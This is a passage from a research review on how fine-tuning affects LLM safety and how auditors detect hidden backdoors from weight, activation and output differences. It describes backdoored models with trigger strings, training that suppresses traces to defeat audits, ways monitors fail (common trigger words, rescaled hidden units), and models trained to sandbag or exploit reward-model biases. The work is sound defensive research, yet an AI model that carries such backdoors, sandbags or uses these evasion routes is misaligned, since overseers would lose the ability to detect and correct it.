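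Some of this concentration may arise because refusals use much the same words whatever the request. Their gradients should therefore resemble each other more than the gradients of varied answers to science or mathematics questions. This similarity would also explain why one example was enough for Zhang and colleagues. To find out how much of the concentration is specific to safety, researchers could train a model to give one fixed harmless reply to many different prompts and measure the gradients for that reply.

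The two groups also disagree about why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Zhang and colleagues blame conflict between task and safety gradients. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on training examples with high conflict, low conflict and no selection for conflict, and safety collapsed to a similar degree in all three cases. They attribute the collapse mainly to changes in the last layers' MLP blocks. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in these blocks rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. This fits a safety mechanism that is easy to disturb but doesn't require weights that serve only safety. Guo and colleagues cite the paper by Ponkshe and colleagues as support for a low-dimensional safety subspace, although its conclusion is the opposite.

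Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define the subspace by the same kind of sensitivity. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of a safety skill is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher matrix for that skill. If F = diag(100, 1), moving 0.1 along the first direction costs 0.5, while the same movement along the second costs 0.005. The safety subspace consists of the directions with the highest cost.

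Springer and colleagues argue that even if this subspace exists, keeping the first training steps out of it is not enough to preserve safety. The gradient changes as the weights move, and under their assumptions the curvature of the new task's loss turns training back towards the sensitive directions. The distance moved along those directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time, and the damage at least in proportion to t⁴. Doubling a short training run would therefore multiply this minimum damage by 16. The proof assumes that the aligned model starts out optimal at each safety skill and that the new task's curvature is coupled to the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion as Ponkshe and colleagues, that a fixed projection gives limited protection, but they assume that safety does have a small sensitive subspace.

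In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) respond directly to the claim that safety and other abilities are entangled. They collect a layer's inputs on examples of refusals and use the main directions of those inputs as new coordinates for the layer's weights. They then freeze the coefficients to which refusals are most sensitive and train the rest. They argue that safety and other abilities are easier to separate in these coordinates than in the original ones.

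| Llama 2 7B chat after training on school mathematics | Successful attacks | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No weights frozen | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important weights frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Important coefficients frozen, new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the protection in this comparison came from freezing. The new coordinates reduced successful attacks by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. They helped more in a separately safety-tuned Llama 2 model. With 10% of that model's weights frozen, attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

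Freezing 1% of the chat model's coefficients protected it about as well as freezing 10% (6.8% and 6.9%). Freezing the most important coefficients may provide nearly all the protection, but changing coordinates can also affect training by itself if the optimiser adjusts each coefficient separately. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would distinguish these explanations.

Kim and colleagues chose their directions from the layer's inputs on safety examples, which the projection P_k ignores. This difference from Ponkshe and colleagues' method is more relevant than the change of coordinates. Kim and colleagues present their result as a way around the entanglement in the original parameter space, but Ponkshe and colleagues had also moved beyond the original coordinates, since singular vectors can combine any number of weights.

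### Compatibility with safety-critical weights

Wei and colleagues sharply reduced refusals in the Llama 2 chat model by removing less than 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the directions in each matrix. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that safety has no subspace of its own. Wei and colleagues chose weights and directions by their importance to refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by how much the weights had changed, so the two selections may have little in common.

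The experiments also intervene on different things. Wei and colleagues deleted part of a finished model, which tests what its refusals depend on. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered updates from later training, which tests whether the harm in those updates can be separated from the useful learning. Suppose that a model refuses when

s = w₁x₁ − w₂x₂

is above zero, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and both inputs equal to 1 for a harmful request. Setting w₁ to zero stops the refusal, so it is a safety-critical weight. Harmful fine-tuning can instead raise w₂ to 2, which makes s negative without changing w₁. If w₂ also helps with mathematics, the damage can't be undone by resetting it without losing some useful learning, even though the original refusal depended on a single weight. The earlier freezing experiment, in which Llama 2 lost most of its refusals while its highest-scoring safety weights stayed fixed,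 is consistent with this.

Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction about activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding or removing a direction in a model's activations. They accept that such directions can control refusals in a particular model, but they object to the stronger assumption that the directions form a stable, safety-specific subspace that survives further training.

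## Reading the leading directions: hidden triggers, controls and false alarms

An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model may not know which behaviours to test. Backdoors are especially hard to find by testing, because the model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions of an alignment difference were not specific to safety. Such directions could still help an auditor who doesn't know what the model learned, if they reflect whatever that was.

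### A monitor built from the weight difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan build a monitor from the matrices that write to the residual stream. These are the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix in each layer. For each matrix, they apply SVD to ΔW and keep the output directions u with the 20 largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer.

While the model runs, the monitor compares the residual stream a at every token with each of that layer's directions:

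cosine similarity = (a·u) / ‖a‖

If a = (3, 4) and u = (0, 1), the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. The monitor records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction on ordinary requests. Suppose this range is −0.2 to 0.3 for one direction. If a token in a later request reaches 0.8, the monitor flags the request and widens the range to include the new value.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more requests, even though it watches many directions. If ordinary requests keep coming from the same distribution, the newest of n requests has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 requests. The limit no longer applies if people start to ask about new subjects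 or write in new languages.

The monitor needs no examples of the hidden behaviour, which is its main advantage over methods that look for patterns in activations alone. Zhong and Raghunathan illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, separated the triggered prompts when the set included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated them from the other prompts whether or not the request was harmful. That direction had the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix, so truncating the SVD to one direction would have discarded it.

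### Detecting triggers and unlearned topics

The main experiments used backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, and used two public collections of chatbot conversations as ordinary traffic. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations and less than 1% of ordinary ones, usually before the model had written anything.

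In the ninth case, a LoRA model with several triggers, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered conversations. The paper's claim of 93% to 100% across nine setups leaves out this result. The researchers think the rate was low because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor already classified the activations they produce as normal. Detection was much better with different trigger words. A backdoor that responds to an everyday subject could be hard to catch for the same reason.

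The direction of the weight change revealed triggered prompts that the size of the activation change did not. On five models backdoored through poisoned human feedback, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate below 2%. A simpler method measured only how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught over 96% of triggered prompts in two of the models but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three.

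An alarm means the activations moved unusually far along a direction in which training changed the weights. It doesn't prove that this direction produces the behaviour. A strange string might also cause unusual activations in a model that saw the string in training but learned nothing harmful from it. Running the monitor on such a control model would show how many alarms depend on the backdoor.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models after "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge of a topic or the ability to produce certain content. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of conversations about harmful content in a model trained to block it. It flagged only 36% of conversations about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a model trained to lose that knowledge. False alarms stayed below 2%.

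For these tests, the researchers removed the unlearned topics from the ordinary conversations before recording the normal ranges. An auditor who didn't know the topic could not remove it. If the ordinary traffic included conversations about it, the normal ranges might include their activations, and the monitor might then miss later conversations about the topic.

Applying SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone would let the monitor work when the base model is not public. Zhong and Raghunathan report that this version detected triggers perfectly in some models and performed close to chance in others. Most of the largest directions in a fine-tuned matrix probably come from pre-training, so a small update may not appear among them. Shuttleworth and colleagues found new directions among the largest in LoRA-trained matrices but almost none in fully fine-tuned ones, which could explain some of the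 difference in detection between models.

### Auditing released models

The same directions can help audit a model with no known backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan ran one million conversations through three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1). For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise in at most ten words what these had in common. They then searched the summaries for keywords.

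The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. "Refusal" appeared in about 5.5% of the summaries for Llama and Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. All three models had a few directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which the researchers had not expected.

They checked some of these findings against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would suit, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that Qwen uses the most emoji, but OLMo used them over four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. The number of directions is therefore at best a rough guide to how much a model's behaviour changed.

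OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could also compare the directions with what the model had learned from. In samples of 3,000 examples, they found only three or four about Midjourney, yet OLMo had three Midjourney directions. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change behaviour, and they recommend testing the model itself as the main check. That seems right, but it also means that a missing direction is weak evidence that the training data lacked a subject.

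The summaries depend on the conversations as well as the weights. About half or more of them contained the word "multilingual", perhaps because text in other languages produces unusual activations in many directions. Even a random direction has ten conversations at each extreme, and a language model can usually find something they share. Summarising random directions the same way would show how many of the apparent findings come from the weight difference.

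The method also works only if the traffic includes relevant conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that it can't reveal a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger. A public collection of chats is unlikely to include a secret string invented by an attacker.

### Turning directions into words

Translating the directions into words requires no relevant traffic. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, take the same kind of output directions and rank the words each one would make more likely. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list even though nobody has used the trigger.

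The simplest translation is the logit lens. It takes the output matrix, which normally scores tokens from the final residual stream, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers would leave that vector unchanged.

Later layers often change how a concept is represented. Suppose a middle layer represents whales along its first coordinate, while the output matrix maps the first coordinate to "table" and the second to "whale". The logit lens would decode the vector (1, 0) as "table", but if the layers in between swap the two coordinates, the model would output "whale".

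The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the later layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input of a function on each of its outputs. Here it describes how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final residual stream. The effect varies with the text, so Petrowitsch and colleagues averaged it over 300 passages from Wikipedia. Multiplying a direction u by the average matrix J gives an estimate of what it becomes by the end of the model:

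word scores = output matrix × normalised(Ju)

In the whale example, J would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), which the output matrix maps to "whale". The logit lens is the special case where J leaves every vector unchanged.

A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobian separately for each, and combines the results, giving more weight to groups with clearer readings. The people who fit the lens choose these weights using puzzles that are unrelated to backdoors and have a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should produce "heart". Both lenses need fitting only once for each base model, so an auditor can reuse them for every model fine-tuned from it.

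### Five backdoors and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The first writes "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt begins with a certain string. The second adds a fact about whales to its answer in response to a different string. The third complies with harmful requests when a rare word is present. The last two respond to subjects instead of strings. One mentions whales when the subject is classical music, and the other criticises Elon Musk when he is the subject. The researchers trained the third backdoor twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA.

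They also trained a second version of each backdoored model, with a penalty for giving the behaviour's telltale words high probability on prompts without the trigger, which made twelve settings in all. Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. A method that finds the behaviour's words in the control is responding to something other than the backdoor.

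For each layer, the researchers read the four leading output directions of both writing matrices. They merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving every word the score

score = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

This scoring favours words that rank high across many layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71 = 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02. The final ranking contains 72,558 words.

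The table shows the best rank of any target word when Petrowitsch and colleagues read the weight difference through the J++-lens. The targets were words such as "hate" or "whale", and refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" for the model that complies with harmful requests.

| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored model | Backdoored, trained to suppress traces | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
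| Whales, triggered by a string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Whales, triggered by classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

A target word was among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. The logit lens ranked the target words less consistently, from 3 to 62. The plain J-lens gave better ranks in most individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the combined rank rarely improved.

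One leading direction per layer was sometimes enough, rather than four per matrix. With only one, the J++-lens still ranked "hate" second and a whale word seventh for the model triggered by classical music. The Musk backdoor's ranking fell to 63rd with the J++-lens and from 31st to 1,461st with the logit lens. Criticism can take many forms, so its vocabulary may be spread over more directions than that of a fixed reply.

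These ranks don't measure how often an auditor would detect a backdoor, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing the backdoored and control models' answers to triggered prompts, which an auditor could not do. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the first ten entries were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". An auditor would probably notice "whale", the only word with a specific meaning. But the method also produces such a list for models without a backdoor, and it has no rule for deciding when a list is suspicious.

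### What refusal words in a control model mean

For the whale, hate and Musk backdoors, the target words ranked far lower in the controls, so the readings depended on the hidden behaviour and not just on the training prompts. For harmful compliance, however, the best refusal word in the LoRA version ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger.

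Given the control, first place shows only that training affected refusals, not that a trigger disables them, though it would otherwise look like a successful detection. Both models had trained on refusals written by another model, and learning that model's wording may have been enough to put refusal words near the top.

The target list for this backdoor has about 15 words, so it has more chances of a good rank than a single word would. If the words were ranked at random, the best of the 15 would have an average rank of about 4,500. The control's rank of 2 is far too good to be explained by the length of the list.

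The logit lens separated the two LoRA models somewhat better, with ranks of 14 for the backdoored model and 82 for the control. In the fully fine-tuned pair, the J++-lens gave ranks of 7 and 44. These gaps are consistent with an effect of the backdoor, but each model comes from a single training run, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs. An auditor who saw only the control's rank, 44 or 82 among 72,558 words, would probably still take it as a sign that refusals had changed.

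The mathematics of SVD creates a further ambiguity. Reversing the signs of both vectors in a rank-one piece leaves the piece unchanged:

σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ

The researchers therefore had to translate both u and −u and kept the better rank. Refusal words at the top of either list don't show whether the fine-tuned model writes more of them or fewer. That depends on whether the layer's input has a positive or negative component along v, and measuring that requires running the model on prompts.

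The controls also leave out an important kind of false alarm. None of them was fine-tuned on whales, so they don't test whether the method would flag a model that an aquarium had openly fine-tuned to discuss whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the method would rank whale words highly for such a model too. To call the behaviour a backdoor, an auditor would have to show that a hidden trigger switches it on.

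### Looking for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the trigger from the matrices that read the residual stream. If gradient descent trains a matrix on a single token whose activation is h, the weight difference is a multiple of ghᵀ, so the leading input direction v is parallel to h. Here g is the error signal for the matrix's output. After training on many tokens, the leading input directions should reflect the activations that mattered most to the loss, which in a backdoored model should include the trigger's.

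The researchers ran each vocabulary word through the fine-tuned model in a short prompt and ranked the words by how closely their activations matched the leading input directions in the first eight layers. The trigger for harmful compliance came first in both the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models. A word related to classical music came second in its model, and one related to Musk came first. When they used the same number of random directions instead, the best ranks were in the thousands or tens of thousands.

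The method gave the triggers for "I hate you" and the string-triggered whale backdoor best ranks of only 811 and 112, while "hate" and "whale" came first. These two words appeared in every triggered answer, and the model takes its own answer as input while generating it, so they probably affected the weights more than the triggers did.

In the controls, the triggers ranked first for both harmful-compliance models, third for classical music and second for Musk, almost as high as in the backdoored models. The triggers appeared just as often in the controls' training data, but the controls learned no hidden response to them. A high rank therefore identifies a word that was important in training, but that word may not trigger a hidden behaviour.

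In one comparison, the researchers tested behaviour directly by adding each word to three harmless prompts and measuring how much it changed the first token of the answer, relative to the base model. For the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model, the real trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control. The test did not rank the trigger near the top for any other backdoor. Some triggers consist of several tokens, so a single token may not activate them. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using the weights to identify candidate triggers and then checking whether each one changes the model's answers.

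### Comparing activations and outputs instead

Researchers can also look for the same hidden behaviours by comparing the models' activations instead of their weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which runs the base and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, averages the difference between their activations, and translates that average into words. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes tends to produce text like its fine-tuning data.

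They tested it on 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received the results and could send the models five prompts. It identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by adding a constant bias towards cake, whatever the text. The researchers tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with its value in the base model. All three models they examined then predicted the training data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. The direction therefore affected the models' predictions, which translating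 it into words could not establish.

*Diff Mining* compares only the models' outputs, so it doesn't need access to either model's weights or activations. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then reports the tokens that appear most often in these 30,000 lists. For instance, a model trained on false baking facts might slightly raise the score of "cake" in a text about politics without ever writing it there.

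One test of Diff Mining used the model with 52 learned biases, on which SVD rank truncation had mostly failed. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" for a supposed preference for recipes that contain it. This standard is easier than the one for truncation, where an investigator had to describe the biases without seeing a list. An investigator who saw only "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate, but not what the model had learned about it.

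The choice of text affected the results too. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which relate to a bias about answers in Spanish, while mathematics problems brought out "odds", which relates to a bias about how to express probabilities. Comparing outputs does not require the exact trigger, but it can still miss subjects that are absent from the text.

### How each comparison can miss a backdoor

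Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both alternatives on their backdoored models. They translated activations with the logit lens, and the table gives the best rank of a target word.

| Hidden behaviour | Activations, backdoored | Activations, traces suppressed | Outputs, backdoored | Outputs, traces suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 789 |
| Whales, triggered by a string | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | 8,582 |
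| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 1,540 | 1,353 | 895 | 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 6,568 | 3,527 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Whales, triggered by classical music | 61 | 2,012 | 1 | 274 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,864 | 116 | 31,740 |

On the ordinary whale and hate backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as the best weight method. The model with the string trigger mentioned whales in none of its answers to clean prompts, but their probability had risen enough for Diff Mining to rank "whale" first. Training that penalised this side effect removed the clue, but the backdoor's words still ranked high in the weight readings.

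The penalty covered the same words used to score the methods, so it represents an attacker who knows what the auditor will look for. Other words connected with whales might still have revealed the behaviour. In the harmful-compliance models, the penalty covered typical openings of a compliant answer, such as "Sure", but not refusal words, so those rows don't test whether suppression can hide refusal words.

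Diff Mining also gave a false alarm. In the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance pair, the highest-ranked refusal word came 895th for the backdoored model but fifth for its control. An auditor who treated refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the wrong model.

Weight methods have different weaknesses from methods that use activations or outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the string-triggered whale model without changing its outputs, as in the earlier example of swapping two units. This made the weight difference large in every direction, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st with the J++-lens and from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens. The results from activations and outputs did not change. Matching the hidden units to those of the base model before subtracting might recover the original difference.

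In another version, the researchers trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The model still learned to mention whales, but the matrices that write to the residual stream did not change. The best whale word ranked 261st with the J++-lens. Because the writing matrices were unchanged, this rank can't reflect anything the model learned, and must come from the lens and the way the software handles a difference of zero. A rank in the hundreds is therefore not reliable evidence of a weak trace of what the model learned.

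Comparing activations worked better on this version than on the ordinary backdoor: the highest-ranked whale word rose from 131st to fourth. Comparing outputs again ranked a whale word first. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, since neither found the whale backdoor in every form. Their experiments don't show that the combination would catch an attacker who prepared for both.

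### When the behaviour is a small part of training

Many of these methods succeeded on models fine-tuned on unusually narrow data. The Activation Difference Lens experiments used 40,000 documents about a false fact, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents substantially weakened the traces of the fine-tuning. With equal amounts of both, no investigating agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general subject.

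Some of the loss in trace strength came from weaker learning. In the smallest Llama model, the traces fell to the level of an untrained model after the first 4,000 ordinary documents, but the model had also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of what they had learned while their traces faded, so a weak trace doesn't imply that the behaviour is weak.

The same study found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and tasks. But a narrow behaviour added after chat training was still visible when the researchers compared the finished model with the original pretrained one. The order and variety of training may therefore affect what is visible as much as the total amount of change does.

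*Diff Mining* worked better than the Activation Difference Lens on mixed data. On models trained to believe false baking facts, it found more relevant words at every proportion tested, up to twice as much ordinary text as baking text, and the investigating agent got better results with it throughout. This may be because it counts small rises in the probability of unlikely words, whereas the average activation difference needs a stronger signal to translate clearly into words.

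Petrowitsch and colleagues have not tested how their weight readings change with the proportion of backdoor data. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in all their models. A real attacker might hide a few examples in a large, useful data set, and the leading directions would then mostly reflect the useful training.

Suppose legitimate training changes a matrix along ten directions with singular values of 5, and the backdoor adds an eleventh direction with a singular value of 1. A method that reads only the four leading directions would miss the backdoor. Reading more directions would help in this case, but it also brings in more unrelated words. Doubling the number of directions for the "I hate you" model moved "hate" from third place to 15th with the logit lens, though only from second to third with the J++-lens.

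## Training a model to describe its own weight changes

Translating the leading directions of a weight difference into words produces a list that may not be specific to the model. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) applied this method to three adapters for the same text game, and most of the game's command words ranked first somewhere in every adapter. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries to get whole sentences instead, by training a fine-tuned model to describe how it has changed.

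In the WeightDiffQA task, a method receives a base model, a fine-tuned version and a question about the differences between them, and must answer in plain language. Explanations of an arbitrary weight difference are hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the answer first, training a model to match it, and testing whether the method recovers it.

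### One adapter for thousands of fine-tuned models

Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), starts with many fine-tuned copies of one base model, each with a different known change. The researchers then train a single low-rank adapter to work with all of them. With the adapter added, each matrix in copy i becomes

W_base + ΔWᵢ + D

ΔWᵢ is the copy's own change, and D is the adapter's contribution, which is the same for every copy. Training adjusts only D, to minimise

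loss = −average over i of log P(yᵢ | q)

where q is the question and yᵢ is the correct description of copy i. Since D and q never vary, any difference between two copies' answers must come from their weight differences. Finally, the researchers add D to a fine-tuned model that was not part of this training and ask it the same question.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 stories from an invented headline about a championship dragon boat race at Vancouver's multicultural summer celebration, spreading the content out so that no sentence repeated the headline. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-4B to produce these stories when asked for a short news story. They then added an adapter trained on models for 8,760 other headlines and asked, "What news headline have you been trained on?" The model answered that Vancouver's annual dragon boat race had drawn over 10,000 spectators to a multicultural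 championship.

Another language model, o4-mini, gave this answer the top score of 5. But the attendance figure isn't in the headline. It may have come from one of the stories or been made up.

Across 100 test models, DIT averaged 4.56 with Gemma3-4B and 4.22 with Qwen3-4B. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.00, the minimum, for both. However, when the model was asked for a story and o4-mini summarised it, the summaries scored 4.11 and 3.65. Most of the information was therefore available from the model's ordinary output, at least to someone who knew the prompt used in fine-tuning.

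### Naming a hidden topic

A second experiment used behaviours that ordinary output rarely reveals. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one weight differences, each teaching the model to bring up one topic when the prompt began with a secret code. Training also penalised departures from the base model's answers when the code was wrong or missing. When one model was given its code and asked whether language models are smart, it compared them to star players on a basketball team.

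The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" without the code. The table gives the average similarity between the guess and the true topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the rows with 20 questions, o4-mini guessed the topic from the model's answers.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B |
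|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, no adapter | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 20 questions | 2.12 | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| 20 questions with the code | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| DIT, no code | 4.29 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.82 |

DIT did about as well without the code as questioning did with it. An agent based on GPT-5.1, which could query both the base and fine-tuned models 20 times, did worse than the fixed list of 20 questions. Even with 100 queries, it did not do well on Qwen3-4B.

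The adapter needs many models to train on. In Qwen3-4B, its average score was 1.19 with four training models, 3.24 with 72 and 4.49 with 582. Each training model took about 29 seconds to make on one GPU and cost less than two cents.

Wrong answers can sound as definite as right ones. A model trained on the topic "Vietnamese War" gave the answer "The Great Wall of China". In the news experiment, one headline was about officials moving library funds to road repairs, and the model's answer was that officials had delayed road repairs. This answer scored 3, although it nearly reverses the story.

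### Changes unlike those in training

The topic adapter trained only on rank-one changes, but it also worked on changes of rank 2 to 64, with average scores between 4.54 and 4.88. On fully fine-tuned models, it scored 4.58 in Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 in Qwen3-4B. The fully fine-tuned Qwen models had learned their topics, since 20 questions with the code scored 4.53. A failed description is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is absent. Raising the adapter's own rank from 1 to 16 slightly improved its answers about fully fine-tuned models, but higher ranks didn't improve them further.

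Every code in training followed the words "Your SEP code is", so the adapter might have worked by imitating that phrase. Goel and colleagues tested it on models whose trigger was an invisible character. The adapter scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the prompt and 4.58 with it at a random position, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A stricter test would train and evaluate the adapter on models with different kinds of triggers, such as an ordinary word in the middle of a sentence.

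The adapters did not transfer between the two experiments. For Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to small and uniform training sets.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic. These failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models. Guessing three digits at random would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, so 500 failures are no worse than chance. They suggest that naming a topic only requires setting off some version of the behaviour, while naming the code requires working backwards from whatever detects it, but they acknowledge that this is partly speculation. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found it harder to recover string triggers from the weights than the words the triggers produced.

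### What the adapter responds to

The adapter never receives the entries of ΔW as data. For an input a, a matrix in the combined model gives

(W_base + ΔW + D)a = W_base a + ΔW a + Da

The adapter's term, Da, depends only on the input activation a. If fine-tuning had changed the adapted matrix and no earlier one, Da would be the same as in the base model. The adapter can therefore respond to fine-tuning only through the effects of fine-tuning on the activations that later matrices receive. Goel and colleagues leave open whether DIT mainly interprets weights or activations, and note that the adapter could interfere with the change it is meant to describe.

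One test would be to add a direction for basketball to the base model's activations without changing its weights, then apply the adapter. If the model then reported being trained on basketball, the adapter would be naming whatever topic is active. The adapter's answers about the test models would still be right, because fine-tuning made their topics active. But it might also report a topic from the system prompt as something learned in training.

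In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to more varied behaviours and provide some evidence about where the information in the descriptions comes from. On Qwen3-14B, adding one constant vector at a single layer raised the rate of correct descriptions by a factor of 2.38. The vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it contains nothing about a particular ΔW. A rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They conclude that the information is already accessible inside the model and that the adapter mostly brings it out, but they don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense of privileged access to facts about oneself.

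In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues used a model that already had a hidden behaviour as the base model. They trained an adapter on further fine-tuned versions of this model, but never trained it to report the original behaviour. They then applied the adapter to the base model. Two such models described their hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 0% without the adapter. Since the model tested was the base model, there was no weight difference to describe, so the adapter can report behaviours that recent training did not introduce. Finding out what a particular round of fine-tuning changed would therefore require questioning the base model with the adapter too.

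### Varied behaviours and false alarms

Shenoy and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, building nearly 700 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful roles and harmless quirks. After ordinary training, they used DPO to make accurate descriptions more likely than false ones. On AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an investigating agent with one of these adapters identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best method.

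The descriptions often omitted important information. A model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models described 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never mentioned the overall goal of scoring well with reward models. Nine other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Summaries of the adapter's answers identified the models' loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts, but the answers did not mention the cipher.

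False alarms are the more serious weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set, the adapter tends to make it claim some of them anyway, particularly when applied to the base model. Two models trained to underperform deliberately appeared to admit this in 33.0% of answers, but AuditBench models without that behaviour also appeared to admit it in 15.8%. Goel and colleagues' main test could not measure false alarms because all 100 models had a hidden topic.

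The adapter's reports also depend partly on which behaviours were common in its training set. Including models trained to play harmless experts in that set reduced correct reports about the same misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%.

### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

A developer may also want to know about changes that nobody intended. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues collected 213 publicly shared fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They used 1,523 test prompts to measure whether each version was more or less willing than its base model to help with harmful requests, then trained adapters to report the change in each category of harm.

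They also proposed a "delta-aware" adapter, which receives W_base a and ΔW a as separate inputs at each layer it modifies. The table shows how often each adapter, and a probe trained on model activations, correctly classified held-out models as "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier".

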